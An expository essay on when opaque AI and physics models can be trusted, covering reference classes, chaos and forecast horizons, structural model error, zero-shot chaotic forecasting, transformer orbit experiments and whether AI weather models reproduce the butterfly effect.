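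Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules performs about as well. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can see which rule applied and challenge a mistake in the record. Rudin also argues more generally that where many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The AI Alignment Forum post *how transparency changed over time* cites a 2018 competition to predict credit risk as another case where a simple algorithm could match a complicated one.

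Others doubt that Rudin's claim holds generally. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Boris Babic and colleagues as saying that the opaque model is "typically the most accurate one". Both claims can be true of different problems. Rudin's is most convincing for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and prior arrests. It has less support when the input is a picture or a global weather map, although she has helped build interpretable image classifiers. The more transparent alternative for predicting Isaias's track, a physics-based model, did worse.

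*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a model can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to London that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even when these are less accurate, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. They will be right about 86% of the time if they follow a 92% accurate opaque system in half of their cases, but about 89% of the time if they follow a 90% accurate interpretable system in nine cases out of ten. But this argument for interpretability holds only while doctors distrust the more accurate system, and good trial results might change their minds.

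### Which past cases count?

The melanoma network that Sullivan discusses outperformed dermatologists on new images. But Sullivan notes in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, that the network is accurate only on white skin. Its overall record is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for a patient with dark skin. This is an instance of the reference-class problem. A process is reliable only relative to a class of cases, and any new case belongs to many classes.

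Suppose a model has forecast the track well for 90% of past storms in the Gulf, but for only 60% of storms that a trough was turning north. Tonight's storm belongs to both classes:

P(good forecast | Gulf) = 0.9
P(good forecast | trough) = 0.6.

Neither class contains the other, so the record yields two answers. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. But if only three past storms were both in the Gulf and turning under a trough, the statistics for that class are hardly adequate. Adding the month and the sea temperature might leave only tonight's storm in the class.

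This is a serious objection to the claim that outside evidence can establish a system's reliability. Durán accepts that systems may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark despite its reported success in the United States. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over circumstances similar to the present one, but this requires deciding which similarities matter.

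Understanding helps with that decision. A meteorologist knows that a trough steers a storm and that being in the Gulf does not in itself, so the 60% figure is probably the better guide. But understanding the atmosphere cannot supply the missing statistics for storms like tonight's. The model's errors may also depend on something with no meteorological importance, such as a change in how a weather centre prepares the starting map. Someone who understood the model might anticipate that error, but someone who understood only the weather probably would not. The problem of choosing the right statistics is not limited to opaque systems. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that practically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it.

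Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem also becomes easier when a system makes predictions about many individuals. Suppose two models disagree about 1,000 patients, one giving each a 30% risk of illness and the other 10%. If 110 become ill, the first model is clearly wrong about that group, and its developers can correct it. Repeating this wherever the models disagree will tend to bring their predictions together. Hospitals may see enough patients to do this, but there are far too few hurricanes to do the same for hurricane forecasts. In either case, the correction helps only if future cases resemble past ones.

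### Are human experts and physics simulations any less opaque?

Some philosophers think that demanding transparency from algorithms is a double standard, because human experts cannot fully explain their judgments either. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none mentioned its position. An experienced radiologist's account of a diagnosis may likewise omit what prompted it. Hospitals still rely on radiologists because of their training, the examinations they have passed and their results.

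The comparison shows that trust cannot always require a complete account of someone's reasoning. But people and networks differ in ways that affect how far a track record can justify trust. Colleagues can ask a radiologist what would change the diagnosis, and they know from long experience how tired or overconfident people make mistakes. Uwe Peters has argued that people's stated reasons also regulate their later conduct, since they try to act consistently with what they said. And if 500 hospitals use the same network, a single flaw can cause the same mistake in all of them, whereas 500 radiologists are unlikely to share every weakness. However, a network is easier to test than a radiologist, because developers can run it on 100,000 old scans and repeat the test after every change.

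Large physics simulations are opaque by Humphreys's definition, because no one can check all their steps. Doboszewski and Elder quote Eric Winsberg's observation that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features of their models make them succeed or fail. But forecasters have relied on physics-based weather models for decades, so it would be inconsistent for them to reject an AI model merely because its calculation is too long to follow.

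Still, Grünke (2022) argues in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* that although opacity is not in itself an obstacle to learning from simulations, machine learning may have a more fundamental kind of opacity, which concerns the model itself. He illustrates the difference with chess programs. The traditional version of Stockfish scored positions using features that people had chosen, such as the safety of the king, while AlphaZero learned its own way of scoring them by playing against itself.

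This difference weakens one support for reliabilism. Engineers can verify a physics-based model by checking whether its code solves the intended equations of motion. They can check that a neural network's code multiplies correctly, but the network is not meant to solve any equations of the atmosphere. Durán and Formanek treat verification and validation as stronger evidence than expert opinion, but for a learned system nearly all of that evidence must come from validation. Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* similarly argues that standard error analysis is not enough for deep networks, because they depart so far from ordinary scientific models. Physics-based models differ only in degree, however, because their formulas for thunderstorms and other small processes also need validation.

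### Higher stakes and independent checks

How much evidence we need depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner observed that we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Sullivan argues that when this risk is greater, we need more outside evidence connecting a learned model with the phenomenon, and more assurance that any account of how the model works is faithful to it.

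She limits this argument to explaining and understanding phenomena, and leaves open whether it applies to using a model. The demand for more outside evidence surely applies there too, but the demand for transparency is less certain to, because rejecting a good model can also do harm, as it would have in the case of Isaias. High stakes are a reason to examine every option more carefully, including the familiar one.

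Doboszewski and Elder consider the Event Horizon Telescope, which links radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. Nobody can compare these images with the black holes themselves. The dishes sample the incoming signal so sparsely that many images fit the data, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps using assumptions about what the source looks like. For the first published image, of the black hole in the galaxy M87, four teams worked separately and all found a ring. Astronomers are now considering machine learning because observations arrive faster than they can analyse them.

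Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust opaque methods here only where other methods independently check the results, and that such checks leave little need to make the opaque methods interpretable. They worry more about the physics simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Those simulations are opaque in Winsberg's sense, since modellers do not fully understand why they succeed or fail. A network trained on them could reproduce their errors, and comparing its output with the same simulations would not reveal those errors.

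People can also provide independent checks. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who looks at the video can see the mistake without knowing why the system made it. If the same system controls a weapon that fires automatically, nobody can catch the mistake before it fires.

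A forecaster two days before landfall has nothing like the guard's video to check, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Forecasters can compare a model with other models, but for Isaias the others disagreed with the DeepMind model. If forecasters had accepted its track only when the physics-based models confirmed it, they would have lost its advantage in the case where it was most useful. They had to judge which model to believe, and they relied mainly on the season's track record.

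## What does chaos do to prediction, with or without known laws?

The season's track record behind the Isaias forecast covered only forecasts made a few days ahead. It would be poor evidence for a forecast three weeks ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors grow until a forecast is no better than a guess, whether it comes from equations or a neural network.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the classic demonstration of chaos in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), using three equations for convection, the overturning of a fluid that is warmer below than above. The equations contain no randomness, yet slightly different starting states can lead to considerably different later ones. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, stays within bounds, never settles into a repeating cycle and amplifies small differences. The bounds matter because exponential growth alone is not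 chaos. Two savings accounts that start a dollar apart and earn the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but their balances remain predictable because an error in the starting balance stays the same percentage of the total.

### How fast errors grow

A single equation is enough to produce chaos. Let x be the number of fish in a pond as a share of the most it can hold, and suppose that each week

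x(next week) = 4x(1 − x).

The population grows when the pond is fairly empty and crashes when it is crowded. If one pond starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301, they are still close after four weeks, at 0.022 and 0.018. After eight weeks they are at 0.448 and 0.719. The gap has grown by a factor of 271, or slightly more than eight doublings in eight weeks.

The gap doesn't double every week. Between the second and third weeks it shrinks from 0.0044 to 0.0012. Mathematicians therefore use a long-run average, the largest Lyapunov exponent λ. For a gap that starts small enough to remain small,

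λ = (1/t) ln(gap at time t / gap at the start), as t becomes very long.

A system with many variables has one exponent for each independent direction in which two states can differ. Gaps grow in some directions and shrink in others, but the fastest growth soon dominates, so λ is the largest exponent. The pond's λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per week. A positive λ is the usual mathematical test for chaos, and the Lyapunov time is 1/λ.

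While an error is small, it grows roughly as error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt). Setting error(t) equal to the largest error we can tolerate and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 2 days, so λ is (ln 2)/2, or 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 1% of the tolerated error, the horizon is (ln 100)/0.35, or about 13 days. Each tenfold cut in the initial error adds only (ln 10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days. A 60-day forecast would require an initial error about a billion times smaller than the tolerated one.

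The forecast horizon also depends on how much error the user can accept. If errors double every two days, a relief agency that can accept a landfall error of 400 km has a horizon six days longer than a county that needs to know landfall to within 50 km, because a 50 km error takes three doublings to reach 400 km.

As Lorenz (1975) pointed out, the theory of chaos implies that predictability will eventually decay, but it doesn't give the rate. The first estimates of how fast errors grow in the atmosphere came from running crude models from slightly different starting states. The familiar two-week limit goes back to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days.

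Any such figure is an average, because predictability depends on the starting state. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with Lorenz's three equations, whose solutions circle in one of two lobes and occasionally cross to the other. From some starting points, a small ring of possible states doesn't spread at all for a while. From others, the ring soon stretches across both lobes, and nobody can say which lobe the system will be in. Forecasters detect the difference by running an ensemble of forecasts, which stay together when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and scatter when it isn't.

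### Why better measurements bring smaller and smaller gains

The horizon formula implies that we can forecast as far ahead as we like if we measure the starting state accurately enough, which is true of Lorenz's 1963 equations. In 1969, Lorenz argued that this is probably false of the atmosphere, because the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, with small eddies inside clouds and clouds inside cyclones a thousand kilometres across. Errors in the position and strength of cyclones double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still. The small-scale errors then spread to larger scales.

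Palmer works through an idealized case. Suppose that we observe the atmosphere perfectly, and that a model with a certain grid predicts cyclones seven days ahead. We then buy a bigger computer and halve the size of the grid boxes. The model now includes motions that it previously missed, but errors in the motions that it still misses grow twice as fast as before. The improvement therefore buys only half of seven days, and the next halving buys half as much again:

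7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days.

The sum in brackets is 2 because halving every term gives the same series without the leading 1, so half the sum equals the sum minus 1. Even an infinitely fine grid would only double the original horizon.

The factor of ½ is a simplification. The slides *Upscale and downscale error growth* (ECMWF, 2017) derive the factor from how wind energy is distributed across scales. If the energy at wavenumber k (large k means short waves) is proportional to k^(−p), the time an error takes to spread to waves twice as long is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, a common value for turbulence, each halving of scale multiplies that time by 0.63, and the series adds up to 2.7 times its first term. For p = 3, every step takes equally long, so there is no finite limit. The limit therefore depends on a measurable property of the atmosphere. Lorenz's calculation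 gave limits of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Palmer calls this finite limit the real butterfly effect, because it is what Lorenz had in mind when he asked in a 1972 talk whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. It is stranger than the sensitivity of the 1963 equations because shrinking the initial error cannot extend the prediction horizon past the limit, although removing the error entirely could make the horizon infinite. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property.

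Others have questioned whether Lorenz's model represents the atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 energy spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many scales can make large motions more predictable, the opposite of what Lorenz described.

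In ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. Large motions contain much more energy than small ones, so a tiny percentage error in a large pattern can degrade a forecast as much as a large percentage error in an eddy. They conclude that large-scale errors may often be what limits such forecasts. If they are right, measuring large patterns better will still improve forecasts, regardless of errors at small scales.

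Physics-based models reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, but most AI weather models do not. A toy system suggests how a model can miss this growth and still forecast accurately. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and the fast variables determine how quickly errors grow in the slow ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about 8 times smaller than the true one, yet it predicted the slow variables better than a network trained on all the variables. A prediction horizon calculated from the full equations may therefore be too pessimistic for a learned model that predicts only the large scales.

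### Predicting a path and predicting a pattern

Nobody can say how many fish the pond will hold in a particular week next year. But over many years, from almost any start, the share of weeks in which x is below some level a is

(2/π) arcsin(√a).

For a = 0.1 this gives about 20%, so the pond will be nearly empty about one week in five, although we can't say which weeks. Mathematicians call this long-run distribution the system's natural measure. Similarly, chaos does not by itself prevent a climatologist from predicting how often a city will have a July heatwave, even though it prevents a forecast for a particular day next July.

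Success at one task does not ensure success at the other. Someone who forecasts the pond by replaying its record from ten years ago will get the frequencies right but nearly every week wrong. A learned model may predict next week well but drift, after hundreds of steps, into populations the real pond never has.

Rounding causes a further problem in long simulations. If a computer keeps 16 digits, the rounding error in the pond's population is about 10⁻¹⁶, and it doubles every week on average. After about 53 weeks, the computed population is unrelated to the true population that began at the same value, so it is not obvious why we should trust frequencies computed from a thousand-week run.

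One justification is shadowing. The computed path is wrong for its own starting value, but a true path from a very slightly different start may stay close to it throughout. The simulation then represents possible behavior of the pond, even though it is not a forecast.

Shadowing works for long periods in hyperbolic systems, where gaps between paths grow in the same number of directions everywhere and those directions stay clearly separate from the ones in which gaps shrink. But Sanjuán notes that most chaotic systems of physical interest are not hyperbolic. In some, the growing and shrinking directions run into each other, and in others the number of growing directions changes from place to place. When a computed path enters a region with an additional growing direction, rounding errors can push it where no true path goes. A true path may then stay near the computed one only briefly. Sanjuán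 expects this to affect most physical systems with many variables, including the weather and the climate. Where shadowing fails, correct equations don't guarantee that the computed behaviour is realistic, so people have to compare a model's long-run frequencies with observed ones.

### When the equation is slightly wrong

An ensemble represents uncertainty about the starting state. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that no comparable remedy exists when the model's equations are slightly wrong, a fault they call structural model error.

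Their thought experiment takes place at the fish pond. An all-knowing Demon has two apprentices, and neither can measure the fish exactly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law. The Freshman uses the equation above, which is nearly right. The true law is

x(next week) = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × 3.2x(1 − 2x² + x³).

For any given population, the two equations' predictions for the following week never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values compatible with one measurement and ran both equations from each. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped at all. The Senior Apprentice's probabilities were still sound, but the Freshman gave high probabilities to populations that did not occur and a very low probability to the one that did. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048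 random starts, the Freshman's eight-week probabilities were close to the true ones only about a quarter of the time. Almost half the time they were as misleading as in the first test.

Even the four-week forecasts are not safe to bet on. The Freshman opens a casino that sets its odds from them, and nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. Each gambler repeatedly bets a tenth of their money on events whose probability, according to the casino, falls in a single range, such as 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. The gamblers know nothing that the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their original money. In 2,048 repeats, most casinos with £1 million in capital go bankrupt within a few rounds, and the last fails after 40. The heavy losses come from events to which the model wrongly gave very low probabilities, which led the casino to offer long odds on them.

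Frigg and colleagues found that the casino could survive by treating no event as less than 20% likely, and so never paying more than five times the stake. A 20% floor would not help the county in the first section, for which evacuation was worthwhile above a 2% chance of a hurricane, because it would evacuate for every storm. Frigg and colleagues leave open how people should make decisions with such odds.

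An error of 0.005 that doubles every week would exceed the pond's whole range after eight weeks, which helps explain when the forecast fails. The horizon formula predicts the same limit for a measurement error of that size. The wrong equation therefore harms the pond forecast mainly because the ensemble makes no allowance for it. Modellers can make some allowance by adding random variation to the formulas for processes too small to resolve. According to Palmer, a weather model first used such a scheme in 1999, and most now have one. The added variation widens the range of outcomes, so the forecast is less likely to exclude what happens, but forecasters cannot use it to find out in which direction the model is wrong.

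Another possible remedy is to run many models and weight their results. Frigg and colleagues reply that nobody can define the set of all possible models, let alone assign sensible weights to them, and that the set people use may not include a correct one.

### The dispute over the hawkmoth effect

Philosophers dispute how far the example generalizes. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith define the hawkmoth effect as sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to the model's starting state. The general argument relies on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its paths essentially the same. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems cannot be closely approximated by any structurally stable system. Frigg and colleagues infer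 that modellers should not assume stability without an argument, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that probability forecasts must go wrong without structural stability.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors reject the inference. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam, 2021) reviews their objections. A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly forecasts from different starting states will separate, but a lack of structural stability gives no such rate. It concerns the shape of the pattern of paths, not distances, so a structurally unstable model might still predict well for as long as anyone needs. The result also depends on which equations count as neighbours of the model, and a broad enough definition will include changes that no climate scientist would take seriously.

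Lam answers that a difference in shape can matter even without a rate, for example if the real climate can settle into a state that the model lacks. But he finds that both sides consider structural error a real worry in some cases and mostly disagree about how widespread it is. Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that the criticisms fail and that structural error in an unstable model limits probability forecasts in principle.

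The pond example refutes the assumption that nearly correct equations always give nearly correct probabilities, but the critics are right that it cannot show how often real forecasts fail in this way. For daily weather forecasts, people can find this out by checking whether the probabilities are calibrated. Learned models need the same check because they have structural error too, and nobody can write down the equation that the network has approximated.

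### Forecasting chaos from data alone

A learned model can predict a chaotic system without being given the equations. The physicist Edward Ott and his collaborators gave the best-known early demonstration in 2017 and 2018. They used reservoir computing, in which a large network has fixed random connections and training adjusts only the weights that turn the network's activity into an output. They trained it on past data from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which can describe the flickering of a flame front and serves as a test case for turbulence. Sanjuán reports that the network predicted the system for about 8 Lyapunov times, and that combining this approach with an imperfect physical model extended this to about 12, so even partly correct knowledge of the laws helped.

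The horizon formula shows how much it helped. If errors grow at their average rate, a forecast that lasts 8 Lyapunov times must start with an effective error about 3,000 (e⁸) times smaller than the tolerated error, and one that lasts 12 must start with an effective error about 160,000 (e¹²) times smaller. The longer forecast therefore corresponds to an effective error about 55 times smaller. Both results came from a simulated system that the researchers could observe far more completely than anyone can observe the atmosphere.

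Sanjuán also describes a neural network that learned to predict the motion of three bodies under their mutual gravity, another classic chaotic problem. Over a limited period, it was accurate and up to 100 million times faster than a leading numerical solver. But it was trained on the output of a high-precision solver, so it benefited indirectly from Newton's laws, much as AI weather models benefit from the physics in reanalysis.

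Ott's networks learned one system at a time. Newer forecasters train on many chaotic systems and then predict unfamiliar ones without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find 20,000 chaotic systems and trained a network only on simulations of them. They report accurate short-term forecasts of new systems, realistic long-run distributions and effective predictions of experimental measurements. *ChaosNexus* (2025) presents a similar model that beat its competitors on a weather dataset without training on it, even when the competitors had trained on up to 473,000 samples from it. In its tests, models trained on chaotic systems also did better than models trained on much larger collections of ordinary time series.

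It is less clear what transfers. *Context parroting* (2025) tested a simple alternative that searches the available data for a stretch resembling the most recent one and copies what came next. On chaotic systems, this method beat the pretrained models in the comparison. In an example with 512 data points from Lorenz's 1963 equations, a general-purpose model called Chronos did extremely well by the same copying strategy, while the other models underestimated the swings and often settled towards the average. Copying can give good short forecasts without any representation of the laws, but it can't produce an event unlike anything in the record.

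Other work tries to predict a system's long-term behavior. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) introduces DynaMix, which reproduces the long-term statistics of unfamiliar systems after training mainly on simulated three-variable systems. It has severe difficulty when the statistics change over time, when a system passes a tipping point, or when fast and slow processes occur together. Other pretrained models have the same weaknesses. The atmosphere combines fast and slow processes, and its statistics are changing as the climate warms.

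*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda and a newer version of Chronos on a simulated food chain. When the food chain was safe, Panda predicted its path accurately for several cycles before the forecast diverged, as expected in a chaotic system. But when the food chain was heading for collapse, neither model predicted it. Chaos alone does not explain that failure, because predicting a collapse does not require predicting the exact path to it. An ecologist with the right equations could run them under the new conditions and see whether the populations survived.

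### Checking short and long forecasts

Knowing a system's laws does not ensure that we can predict it. The Senior Apprentice knows the pond's exact law and still cannot say how many fish the pond will hold a year from now, whereas the reservoir network can predict for a while without knowing the laws. We can find out which method works for short forecasts by comparing predictions with outcomes. A weather centre that issues a three-day forecast every day gets 365 outcomes a year. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so these amount to fewer than 365 independent tests, but a serious fault in ordinary conditions will usually show up within a season or two.

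Long-range claims can't be checked this way. In 2009 the UK Climate Projections gave detailed local probabilities for the rest of the century. Frigg and colleagues note that these included probabilities for the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. There will be only one such day, and its temperature alone could not show whether the probabilities were right. Modellers can test their methods on past decades, but they already know what happened then, and the climate of 2080 will be different.

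Frigg and colleagues stress that their doubts about such detailed probabilities don't extend to human-caused climate change, for which there is evidence from basic physics and observations. Lam argues that the limits of climate models make it more important to understand the underlying processes when deciding how much confidence a projection deserves. An opaque model may have an excellent record at three days, but neither it nor a physics-based model has a comparable record for 2080. Physics can still give us reasons to expect some broad changes, such as hotter summers, even when nobody can justify a precise probability for a particular day.

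## Do accurate learned models capture the workings of what they predict?

Physics is a basis for expecting hotter summers because it describes how the climate works. A learned model could be a similar basis only if it had also captured some of those workings, and we can't determine from its accuracy whether it has. Researchers can look for evidence by testing the model on a task that has a known physical answer but was not part of its training.

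The motion of the planets is a good place to start, because we know exactly what the model would have to capture. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers could use his rule to predict orbits very accurately, but it did not explain why the orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation does. It gives the force between two bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

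F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do answers to questions that his rule leaves open, such as where a planet would go after a collision.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also captures Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most chatbots) to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

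They then fine-tuned the network, or trained it a little further, to output the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other solar systems and had a program search for a formula that linked the predicted forces to the masses and the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the search with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law, so the search method did not cause the earlier failures.

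Force is only one quantity, so they also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and a network sees only the moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and repeat the process with many sets of labels. A network that extrapolates from the walker's position should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and often different labels to sequences that end in different places.

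The transformer scored 0.48 for matching labels and 0.68 for distinguishing positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Yet the next move it rated most likely was always legal. An orbit's state, the counterpart of the walker's position, consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

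Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board from the moves. The networks often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed for the task they were originally trained on.

A network that does poorly on the probe may still compute the relevant quantity. It might compute forces while predicting orbits but fail to reuse them after fine-tuning. Whether or not it does, applying the network to a new physical question would give disappointing results.

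### A reply that recovers Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, initially random. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this imperfectly, and the best linear estimate of position from the codes had an R² of about 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to work out the distances used in an inverse-square law.

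Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first this made long predictions worse, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. The resulting network was more accurate than the version with bins, but it still wasn't Newtonian. When it was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but encoded the force less well, at about 0.9. The R² for force rose to about 0.999 only when they limited the network to the latest two positions.

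Two positions are enough because Newton's laws determine acceleration, and for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull there causes an acceleration of 1. In a time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.02, 0.20). The sun's pull shifts it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.98, 0.20), which is back on the circle. A network that sees only two positions can't predict the next one accurately unless it computes something equivalent to the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

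This makes the reply convincing for the task it tested, but that task was easier than the one in the original experiment. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass, so the network never had to infer it, whereas the masses varied in the original. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces in the network's internal activity, and Vafa and colleagues had warned that information can be decoded from that activity even when the network doesn't use it.

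The experiments show that transformers can predict orbits accurately in quite different ways, and that details of the training affect which way they learn. The less mechanistic network can even be more accurate. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one because a fit to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between them by their scores would therefore have chosen the ellipse-fitter. That choice would matter if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, because the Newtonian network would need only two observations of the new orbit, while the ellipse-fitter would still be using points from the old one.

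### Missing butterflies

No single formula describes the workings of the atmosphere, so meteorologists test whether AI weather models reproduce specific behaviours that physics predicts. One is the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of tiny errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested for it in Pangu-Weather, one of the first AI models to rival the best physics-based forecasts, and found that tiny errors grew far too slowly.

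In 2026 they published *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a larger study of six AI models. They started every model from five versions of the atmosphere on June 26, 2021, a day of strong thunderstorms over North America. The versions differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in a normal forecast. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on a grid fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly.

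In ICON, wind variance among the five runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Variance is a squared quantity, so typical wind differences grew about 300-fold, which cancelled most of the thousandfold reduction in initial uncertainty. The differences grew first at small scales and where rain was falling, then spread.

None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast and GenCast showed some, but it was unrelated to rainfall and looked like numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost their fast growth when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor. Changing the processor can't alter how thunderstorms behave, so that growth must have been an artefact.

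After about two days, however, differences grew at a similar rate in all the AI and physics-based models. Selz and Craig also cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error growth only when initial errors are below about 10% of their present size. Today's larger initial errors help explain how AI models can forecast so well without reproducing the effect.

Newer AI models generate their own ensembles, which might represent uncertainty more realistically. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for the same date in June 2021. In all four, the scale at which the members differed most grew over time, as it should. But NeuralGCM's ensemble version started with too little variation at scales of about 400 km and did not show the expected rapid growth there. The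 other three started with about as much small-scale variation as they could be expected to reach, so we can learn little from this comparison about how tiny errors would grow in them.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much energy the winds had at each scale. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's AI ensemble had realistic amounts, but those amounts changed in the wrong way over five days. In the physics-based ensemble, small-scale motions lost energy while the largest ones gained it. In GenCast and ECMWF's AI model, energy built up at small scales. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver for large motions with a network for small processes, came closest to the expected transfer of energy between scales but had too little energy at small scales. The evidence about transfer is indirect, since small-scale motions can also lose energy through friction, and it comes from a single starting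 date. Still, it shows that a forecast can have realistic amounts of energy at every scale while the processes that maintain them are wrong.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a stranger departure from physics. They trained one network to predict tomorrow's weather from today's and an otherwise identical network to predict yesterday's. They ran each in daily steps and counted a prediction as skilful while its large-scale pressure pattern, measured as departures from normal, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the pattern in reanalysis data. The forecasts stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the backward predictions for 6.5 days.

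It may not seem surprising that a network can work out last week's weather. But running a physics-based model backwards fails catastrophically, because friction and mixing destroy information. The spread of heat along a metal bar is a simple example. If we describe the temperature as a sum of waves, a wave with wavenumber k shrinks over time t by the factor

e^(−κk²t),

where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat. Suppose a long wave shrinks by 10% in an hour. A wave a tenth as long has a k ten times larger, so it shrinks 100 times as fast, to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of its original size. When we run the equation backwards, we have to undo this by multiplying the short wave by about 38,000. Any error in it grows by the same factor and soon ruins the calculation.

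Chaos adds to the difficulty. Lorenz's 1963 equations have Lyapunov exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.57. Running time backwards reverses their signs, so the largest exponent becomes about 14.57 and small errors grow at about 16 times the forward rate.

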